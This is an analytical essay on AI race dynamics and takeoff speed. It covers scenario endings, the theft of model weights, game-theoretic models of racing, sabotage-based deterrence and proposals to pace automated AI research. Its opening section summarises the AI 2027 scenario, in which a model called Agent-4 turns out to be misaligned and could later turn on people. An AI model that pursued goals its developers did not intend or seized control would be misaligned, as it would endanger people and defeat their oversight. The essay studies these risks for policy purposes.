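*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has two endings that differ over whether the leader uses its lead to slow down. It can illustrate how different factors might interact, but it is not evidence of what would happen. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

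Kokotajlo and colleagues put the initial lead of OpenBrain, the leading American company, over its competitors at three to nine months. China steals the weights of the leading American AI and stays almost level. AI passes the human level in mid-2027. Then OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model because China is so close behind. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028, so the takeoff lasts well under a year. AI automates most of the economy by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could turn on people as early as 2030.

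AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recaps the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds up again from weaker models that it can understand better. The American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic rivals, which helps it stay ahead of China despite the lost time. Superintelligence arrives only a few months later than in the race ending.

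OpenBrain has the same lead in both endings until it makes its decision. The extra compute then allows it to slow down. Without that compute, a company almost level with its rival could delay only very briefly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the slowdown ending is a "terrifying path" and that nobody should aim for it, since it relies on one developer solving alignment at the last minute.

In the newer scenario, from 2026, two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. If replacing a misaligned model took OpenBrain three months, both would overtake it unless they stopped as well.

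### Stolen weights

A developer can lose its whole lead if a rival steals its model's weights, because the rival doesn't have to repeat the research that produced them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's fear that China could steal a superintelligence mid-takeoff, leaving American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models going badly wrong. Christiano told him that if a company delayed deploying a very powerful AI for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak.

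A longer pause gives thieves more time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a theft is 10 percent a month. The risk is then 27 percent over a three-month pause and 47 percent over a six-month pause. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 2 percent, the six-month risk falls to about 11 percent. A developer with a year's lead and poor security may therefore lose that lead to theft before the year is over.

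The thief would still need chips to improve the stolen AI. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute and λ at 0.6, it would do research about a fifth as fast as the leader. If the leader then paused for three months, the thief would make only as much progress as the leader makes in about 17 days, and the leader could overtake it about three weeks after resuming. So a theft wouldn't make every later pause disastrous, at least while the thief was short of chips. This is less reassuring if the stolen AI is already good enough for hacking or weapons design, because the thief could use it without improving it first. The leader's government might also refuse to allow a pause while a rival state had the same AI.

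In the interview *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) concludes that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters more. He especially wants them to pause progress on algorithms. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model would have to secure the weights and test the model at the same time, with a rival perhaps three months behind.

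Anthropic's six-week delay is a small version of this. Amodei says its main purposes were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so a rival can't check how much of its lead Anthropic has given up.

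## Does expecting a fast takeoff make the race fiercer?

Expecting a fast takeoff probably makes the race fiercer, because finishing second looks much worse. But people who also expect a fast takeoff to be very hard to control have a reason to hold back.

A lead of a few months can outlast a short takeoff but covers only a small part of a long one. A government three months behind its rival might therefore spend almost any amount to catch up if it expects takeoff to last six weeks. If it expects takeoff to last three years, it probably has better uses for the money.

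### Two states and four outcomes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model this choice as a simple game. Each of two states either races or holds back, and each outcome gets a score. They start with scores that represent the view of people who favour racing, then change them in three steps to reflect their own arguments. The table shows one state's scores.

| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
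|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After lowering the value of winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the view that favours racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

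Adding the risk of catastrophe makes a mutual race worse but doesn't give either state a reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant once the value of winning falls to 3. Even then, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races. Racing is the worse response to a rival that holds back only when the benefits of cooperation are included. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can cooperate.

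They warn that only the order of the scores matters. Their table also includes the risk of catastrophe only when both states race, but a state racing alone could lose control of its AI too, and both states would suffer.

### When does racing stop paying?

The table below keeps the same structure but replaces the scores with two probabilities:

- p is the chance that the first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage.
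- q is the chance that racing ends in a loss of control, whether one state races or both do.

A decisive advantage is worth 6 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Without one, each state gets 3, the same as if neither had raced. If either state loses control, both get 0. A state that races alone always finishes first, and two racing states are equally likely to win.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
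|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 3(1 − q)(1 − p) |
| Race | 3(1 − q)(1 + p) | 3(1 − q) |

Suppose q is 20 percent, and that p is 80 percent in a fast takeoff but only 10 percent in a slow one.

| Outcome for this state | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Only this state races | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Only the rival races | 0.5 | 2.2 |

In the fast takeoff, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, while in the slow one each state does best by copying its rival, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. If the rival races, holding back lowers a state's payoff by about 1.9 points in the fast takeoff but only 0.24 in the slow one. So a state that expects a fast takeoff should be willing to give up about eight times as much to avoid being left behind.

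Racing stops being the dominant strategy when the odds of losing control, q/(1 − q), exceed p. The next table shows the highest q at which a state still gains by racing against a rival that holds back. The last column assumes that losing control scores −6 instead of 0, which makes the gap between losing control and losing to a rival equal to the gap between losing to a rival and winning.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (p) | Highest q if losing control is as bad as losing the race | Highest q if losing control is much worse |
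|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 44% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 20% | 17% | 6% |
| 10% | 9% | 3% |

These limits don't apply if the rival is already racing and the risk of losing control is the same whatever the state does. Racing is then always better. But a second racer might add to the risk. If q is 20 percent with one racer and 40 percent with two, and losing control scores 0, a state should hold back even against a racing rival when p is below 25 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

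The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states with unequal capabilities and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. If one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. If losing control would be harmful enough, both pause. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive.

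With a 15 percent risk in the simpler game above, racing against a rival that holds back pays if the chance of a decisive advantage is more than about 18 percent, or 53 percent if losing control is much worse than losing the race. Roussel and colleagues think people increasingly see loss of control as very costly, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. But a poll of the public is weak evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to win. (Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.)

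### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival would depend on staying ahead of China. He also thought a lead would make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on alignment during an intelligence explosion. The United States could then oversee the creation of international safety rules from a position of strength.

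This argument is hard to dismiss if the rival will race anyway. In the fast takeoff above, holding back against such a rival reduces a state's score from 2.4 to 0.5, and the rival might still lose control of its AI. Waiting may also help safety research less than people hope, because researchers may need advanced AI both to study and to use in their work.

Some American officials have made similar arguments. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

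Some of these arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that if America falls behind China in AI, it will fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. That could be true even if takeoff lasted thirty years, so a country can want to lead in AI without treating a three-month delay as a disaster.

### Would the winner stay in control?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of the case for racing but argues that those premises make a race self-defeating. A state could gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI capabilities rose extremely quickly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise. Its AI would also have to overcome rivals' nuclear deterrents. But the risk of losing control of the AI should also be highest when capabilities rise that quickly.

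In the game above, a faster takeoff therefore raises both p and q. If p rises from 10 to 80 percent and q rises from 5 to 30 percent, racing is still dominant, provided losing control is no worse than losing the race. If q rises to 50 percent instead, racing is no longer dominant. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives the winner good reason to be afraid, but it doesn't establish that holding back is the better choice, because they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

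Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials could still tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. In a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Katzke and Futerman also think a race could start a war, because a state that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. They see only three ways to race without a significant risk of war: the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win. Secrecy would be difficult for such a large project. And if the rival has a real chance of winning, the state that started the race can't be confident of victory.

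Rendall and colleagues find similar gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

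### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the lead may matter more than reaching one particular level of AI, though people who favour racing sometimes talk as if AI becomes decisive at such a level. An AI at level 30 might easily defeat a rival with an AI at level 15, but not one at level 29. The rival could also steal the leader's model weights. An intelligence explosion fast enough to open a large gap might leave nobody in control of the result.

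Arbel and Tokson say the AI race has no finish line. Landing on the Moon ended the space race, but a country that takes the lead in AI has to keep defending that lead. They think the only way to win permanently would be to conquer a rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Few people who talk about "winning" the race say they want to do any of these.

Leaders also find it hard to keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. A few countries and companies have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades,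 but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience that are much harder to copy.

Four months is a short time in a long arms race, but it could be longer than a whole takeoff. Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement might produce a lasting lead, but they doubt it will. They expect diminishing returns and think rivals would soon catch up once the rivals' own AI began improving itself.

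But the leader may be able to win even if its progress doesn't accelerate forever. In the earlier example, each doubling of software efficiency took longer than the last, yet the first five took only 20 months. A rival that starts three months later may stay three months behind and have much weaker AI the whole time. Leaks are therefore a weaker argument against racing if takeoff is fast, because they may come too late to help the loser.

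### What if the rival attacks first?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that fear of sabotage could prevent a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. A state that saw a rival close to building superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, launch open cyberattacks or bomb its data centres. If both states expected this, neither would try to race ahead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets.

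Expecting a fast takeoff could then make takeoff slower. In the 23-month worked example, where each doubling is faster than the last, an attack that destroyed half of a developer's chips at the start would lengthen takeoff to about 35 months. The same attack after ten doublings would add only about three months. To cause much delay, a state would have to attack early, when it might not yet have enough evidence to justify it.

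There are several other problems:

- Destroying data centres doesn't stop progress in software and hardware elsewhere, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI without stopping it permanently. If factories keep making chips in the meantime, the takeoff could be faster when it finally happens.
- If developers learned to defend themselves well against hackers and spies, missiles might be the only threat left. A state could then start a war because it wrongly believed that a certain data centre was training a dangerous AI.
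- A threat works only if the other side believes it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though they think it more likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.
- A state that expects an attack has a reason to hide its project and finish quickly, which could make the race worse.

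*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defends the view that powerful states would be likely to threaten sabotage, and argues that governments can make the situation more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided, partly because a race without such threats could also end in nuclear war. The threats seem most useful in a takeoff lasting years, when governments would have time to notice a sprint and respond. In a takeoff of a few weeks, they would have much more reason to attack but might find out too late.

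### Does a slow takeoff attract more racers?

A slow takeoff could make the race fiercer by attracting more competitors. If weaker AI is already profitable, more companies can afford to develop it and more investors will want to fund it. Governments also have more time to notice the progress and start their own projects. If AI went from unimpressive to superhuman in a month, most of these competitors would not have time to join.

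But the number of competitors may affect spending less than the value of winning does. Suppose each company's chance of coming first equals its share of total spending on the race, and each spends whatever is best for itself. Two identical companies will then together spend half the difference in value between winning and losing. Ten identical companies will together spend nine tenths of it, or 80 percent more. If a fast takeoff makes that difference eight times as large, two companies will spend eight times as much.

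This leaves out spending that pays for itself. Companies would buy chips to serve their customers even if coming first brought no extra reward. A slow takeoff might therefore attract more companies and more money overall, while making each company less desperate to win.

Takeoff speed could also affect safety in either direction. A large company with shareholders may be less willing than a small laboratory to spend a tenth of its budget on precautions. But a slow takeoff also allows more time for small accidents, which could frighten customers and lead governments to regulate before the AI becomes more dangerous.

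### Beliefs that come true

In the slow takeoff above, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to race. If both states put the chance at 70 percent, both race, and each seems to have been right about the other. At 50 percent, both hold back. Only the states' beliefs differ between the two cases, not the technology, so those beliefs decide whether there is a race.

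A state's choice can also change what its rival does. In the fast takeoff, racing is dominant only if the rival's choice is fixed. Suppose racing is certain to make the rival race too. The state can then expect a payoff of 2.4 from racing, and it would do better by holding back if it thought the rival was at least 77 percent likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this danger a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a state that races to avoid losing may persuade its rival to start racing.

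Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. They also point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

There is some evidence on the other side. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a one-sided moratorium partly because the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investments. That is only about 7 percent of what four American companies planned to spend on all capital projects in 2026 alone. The plan is also just one company's, so it doesn't establish that the Chinese government is racing. But if American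 officials treat it as proof and speed up, Chinese officials may have more reason to race too.

A race for self-improvement is easier to see among companies. TIME's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate AI research, and says that people building AI fear that a violent acceleration will come soon. Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research.

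A company that expects a fast takeoff may move chips from serving customers to improving its AI, which would make the takeoff faster.

It is less clear that expecting a fast takeoff caused the companies to race. Automated researchers would save them time and money even in a slow takeoff, so the companies would probably want such systems anyway. Expecting AI to speed up its own development has also given Dario Amodei a reason to slow down as well as a reason to compete. He has postponed Anthropic's next large training run and asked for legal limits on using new models for research.

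Better evidence would come from comparing companies with similar revenue and numbers of chips but different expectations about takeoff. If the companies that expected a fast takeoff consistently used more of their chips to automate research, and increased that share when a competitor got close, their beliefs would probably be making the race fiercer.

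## Can rivals agree to slow a takeoff?

Rivals could agree to slow a takeoff, but none of the main attempts at an agreement in 2026 limits how fast anyone does AI research. Each side would need to check what the other is doing, and the research that drives a takeoff is the hardest part of AI development to check.

If a developer with a three-month lead pauses alone for six months, it ends up three months behind. It keeps its lead if its rival pauses for the same six months. A joint pause therefore lets developers slow down without losing ground to each other, provided that nobody cheats.

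The two-state game in the previous section gives a rough idea of how reliably each state must be able to detect cheating. In the fast takeoff, a state scores 3 if both hold back, 2.4 if both race and about 4.3 if it races alone. Suppose both promise to hold back and one secretly races. If the other finds out in time and starts racing too, the cheater gets 2.4, less than the 3 it would have got by keeping its promise. If the other never finds out, the cheater gets 4.3. Cheating therefore raises a state's expected score unless the other state has at least a 69 percent chance of discovering it in time.

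In the slow takeoff, a developer that races alone scores only 2.6, so it gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody can detect it. Inspections therefore matter most when takeoff is fast, which is also when inspectors have the least time to detect cheating.

### What the rivals have agreed so far

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the text and lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among its supporters.

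The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. According to Fortune (2026), they said the world currently lacks such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise reads the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination. The modest request probably made it easier for so many employees to sign, but a government could also grant it in full without slowing AI research.

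Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The US government had already held up some products. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But restricting access to a finished model doesn't stop its developer from working on the next one.

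Dario Amodei went further in September. He had hoped that AI companies would compete to be the safest, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that he had become convinced the risks required "even more prudence", as Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes him. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
- The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
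- Countries cooperate to manage the pace globally.

A company can take only the first of these steps on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which didn't commit his company to anything. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

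*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that by December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei had also set out five things he wanted in AI legislation. All of this is still voluntary, and an evaluator who sees that a company is moving too fast may have no power to slow it down.

Both governments rejected Amodei's call. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads the firm's technology policy research, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

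On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor might find that a company was ignoring its own controls, but a company that followed them could still automate its research as fast as it liked.

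Trump had also met Xi Jinping that month. Reuters and Axios reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which were due to start in November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement doesn't require either country to limit its research, but a working channel would at least let one government ask the other about suspicious activity before reacting to it.

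The two countries have made one earlier promise about AI, agreeing in November 2024 not to let it make decisions about nuclear weapons (*AI race needs a brake pedal*, The Korea Times, 2026). That promise needed no inspectors because neither government had much to gain by breaking it, but a government that secretly automated AI research during a pause might gain a great deal.

Congress could make some limits binding on American companies. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if all of them supported a bill, they would need four more senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. 80,000 Hours thinks narrower measures have a better chance,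 such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones, which would amount to a pause for any company with poor security.

### Limiting training, research or ideas

In November, people in ten states voted on data centres. They supported restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. But companies can build elsewhere, and researchers can keep improving algorithms on the chips they already have.

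A cap on training runs has a similar weakness. Suppose governments limit each run to a tenth of the compute that human-level AI would otherwise need. Developers could still reach it by making their software ten times as efficient. At the recent rate of one doubling in efficiency every nine months, this would take about 30 months.

In the worked example, the takeoff that follows lasts 15 months instead of 23, because the cap applies to training but not to running copies of a finished model. With software ten times as efficient, a developer can run ten times as many AI researchers, which makes research about four times as fast when λ is 0.6. But the remaining ideas are also about 2.5 times as hard to find, so the net speedup for each doubling is about 1.6 times.

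An agreement can lengthen the takeoff only if it restricts the research feedback loop itself, for example by limiting how many chips each developer may use for research once AI is doing that research.

| Limit | Arrival of human-level AI | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | On time | 23 months |
| Training runs capped at a tenth | About 30 months late | 15 months |
| Half the chips for research during takeoff | On time | 35 months |
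| A tenth of the chips for research during takeoff | On time | Almost 8 years |
| A sixteenth of the chips for research during takeoff | On time | About 10 years |

The cap on training would work better if many discoveries depend on large training runs, because software progress would slow down too. The limits on research chips would also work better if experiments are a bottleneck. But each doubling of efficiency would still take less time than the last. To keep every doubling at three months, governments would have to take away about a fifth of the research chips after each one.

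Large training runs are the easiest activity to check because they use a huge number of chips for weeks and a lot of electricity. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could begin with sales records and then visit the data centres.

To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would need not only a count of chips but also records of every large computing job and a way to tell whether any were missing. A chip does much the same work whether it is helping a customer repair some code or repairing the developer's training code, and chips doing either job may be in the same building. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government, tells Shapira that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

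An agreement to slow a takeoff could work even if inspectors missed some hidden chips. Suppose OpenAI, with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, would take 23 months to complete the doublings. Starting from the same human-level AI, a secret project with 100,000 would need more than ten years, and one with 500,000 would need four. If an agreement stretched everyone else's takeoff to ten years, it could probably survive the smaller project but not the larger one. The larger one would be much harder to hide, though, because it would use several hundred megawatts of electricity.

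Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips. A researcher might find a better training method with a few small experiments and describe it on one page. No satellite or electricity meter would reveal the discovery, and an employee who left the company could take it with them.

Inspectors could measure the results instead. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, meaning how badly they predict text before any further training. If perplexity fell sharply while training compute grew at its usual rate, that would probably mean the developer had found a better algorithm. But this works only if the developer submits its best model, and it would miss improvements from later stages of training. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

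Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, which Christiano has complained about, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the best test so far of outside inspection, Anthropic invited METR in, but METR still couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Without that evidence, Chinese officials would have no reason to trust an American group's conclusions about an American company, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese inspector's report on a Chinese company. Inspectors from the rival country would be more convincing, but each government would worry that they would take its companies' best ideas home.

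*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected at a November event that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The objection is strong against policing ideas, because inspectors would have to watch what individual researchers write and discuss. It is much weaker against limits on chips, which governments could enforce mainly at large data centres.

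### Christiano's brakes and Plan A

Paul Christiano gave the last of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 11 November. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists the lecture's subjects as scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation.

Christiano described how AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He doubts that companies and governments could react in time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He wants an immediate slowdown in which developers would stop training bigger and smarter models for now, while people could keep using the existing ones.

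According to BetaKit, he said in the second lecture that there was no real evidence that progress would slow within the next four years.

A pause now would mainly postpone human-level AI. It would lengthen the takeoff only if companies and governments used the time to set up inspections and security that would still work once AI was doing the research. Otherwise, the same takeoff would start later, possibly with more chips available.

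*Plan A* is a more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. Lawfare explains that the group tests a policy by writing out in detail how it might work, a method the group calls "scenario scrutiny".

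The plan has four main principles:

- Governments prevent automated research from causing a rapid explosion in capability.
- Developers make their research transparent.
- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI.
- Governments can reverse course if the plan goes badly.

Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would lengthen the takeoff by ten years only if the date of full automation of AI research stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that automation is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If superintelligence followed in 2030, the takeoff would last one or two years. If Plan A delayed only superintelligence, the takeoff would last about 11 or 12 years. If Plan A delayed both by ten years, the takeoff would be as short as before.

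The scenario seems to be mostly about a longer takeoff. 80,000 Hours says the economy could double every year during the slowdown, and in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. AI that can replace that many workers would probably be at or near human level years before 2040.

Transparency would make it easier to notice cheating on an agreement to slow down, but it would also spread useful discoveries. In the earlier example, three developers took 45 months to complete a takeoff when they kept their research secret, and 23 months when they shared all of it. An agreement that made research public without limiting how much was done could therefore speed up takeoff.

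Spreading AI more widely also has mixed effects. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes how Plan A would distribute power among more companies and countries, which would give inspectors more places to visit. But if many countries had advanced AI, one that cheated would be less likely to gain a decisive advantage. In the two-state game, lowering the chance of such an advantage from 80 to 10 percent removed the incentive to race secretly.

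Developers could start Christiano's slowdown before any treaty existed, although rivals would still put pressure on them. Plan A needs two governments to act decisively, and both rejected pacing in September. Harris thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI disaster with many deaths, and wants the United States to have the tools to enforce a deal ready by then. He may be right about the politics, but a takeoff of a few months might not include a disaster large enough to cause negotiations and small enough to leave time for them.

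The Institute for Progress proposes a more cautious plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Governments would set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, including better verification technology. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but China might see this as more evidence of a race.

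### Objections to a joint slowdown

Some developers would be outside any agreement between the United States and China. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. The remaining tenth is probably at least as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but it is split among many countries and companies. These outsiders could start from open-weight models, but they would have less to copy once the leading developers stopped, and the two governments could block chip sales to them. An agreement could probably hold for a few years without them, but it might have to include them if it were meant to last until 2040.

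A deal between companies could also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 1969, the US government sued carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology. AI companies that agreed to delay better models might face a similar case, even if they did it for safety. Each company can decide on its own to let in outside evaluators, so that doesn't create the same problem. A law that set the same limits for every company would also avoid it.

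A slowdown would delay some of the benefits of AI. One subject of *ModelTalk* is how much an 18-month pause would set back cures for cancer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* replies that existing models would still be available and that people have barely begun to use them in science and medicine. This is true, but some cures may need better models.

A pause could be worthwhile even if those lost benefits were very large. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so delaying a complete cure by 18 months would result in around 15 million more deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, a pause would still save more lives on average than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. People who consider extinction extremely unlikely, or who think a pause would do nothing to prevent it, will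 reasonably disagree.

China Daily's accusation that Amodei is protecting Anthropic's profits is also partly reasonable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he proposed the slowdown, and strict rules can protect large companies from new competitors. But more than a thousand employees of several competing companies had already signed the July letter, which makes it harder to explain the whole campaign as Anthropic's business strategy.

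Who benefits from an agreement would depend on what it limits. A shared cap on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, while a freeze on the number of chips each developer has would probably keep the leader ahead. The United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, so China has good reason to prefer a limit on capability and the United States a limit on chips. Counting chips is much easier than measuring capabilities.
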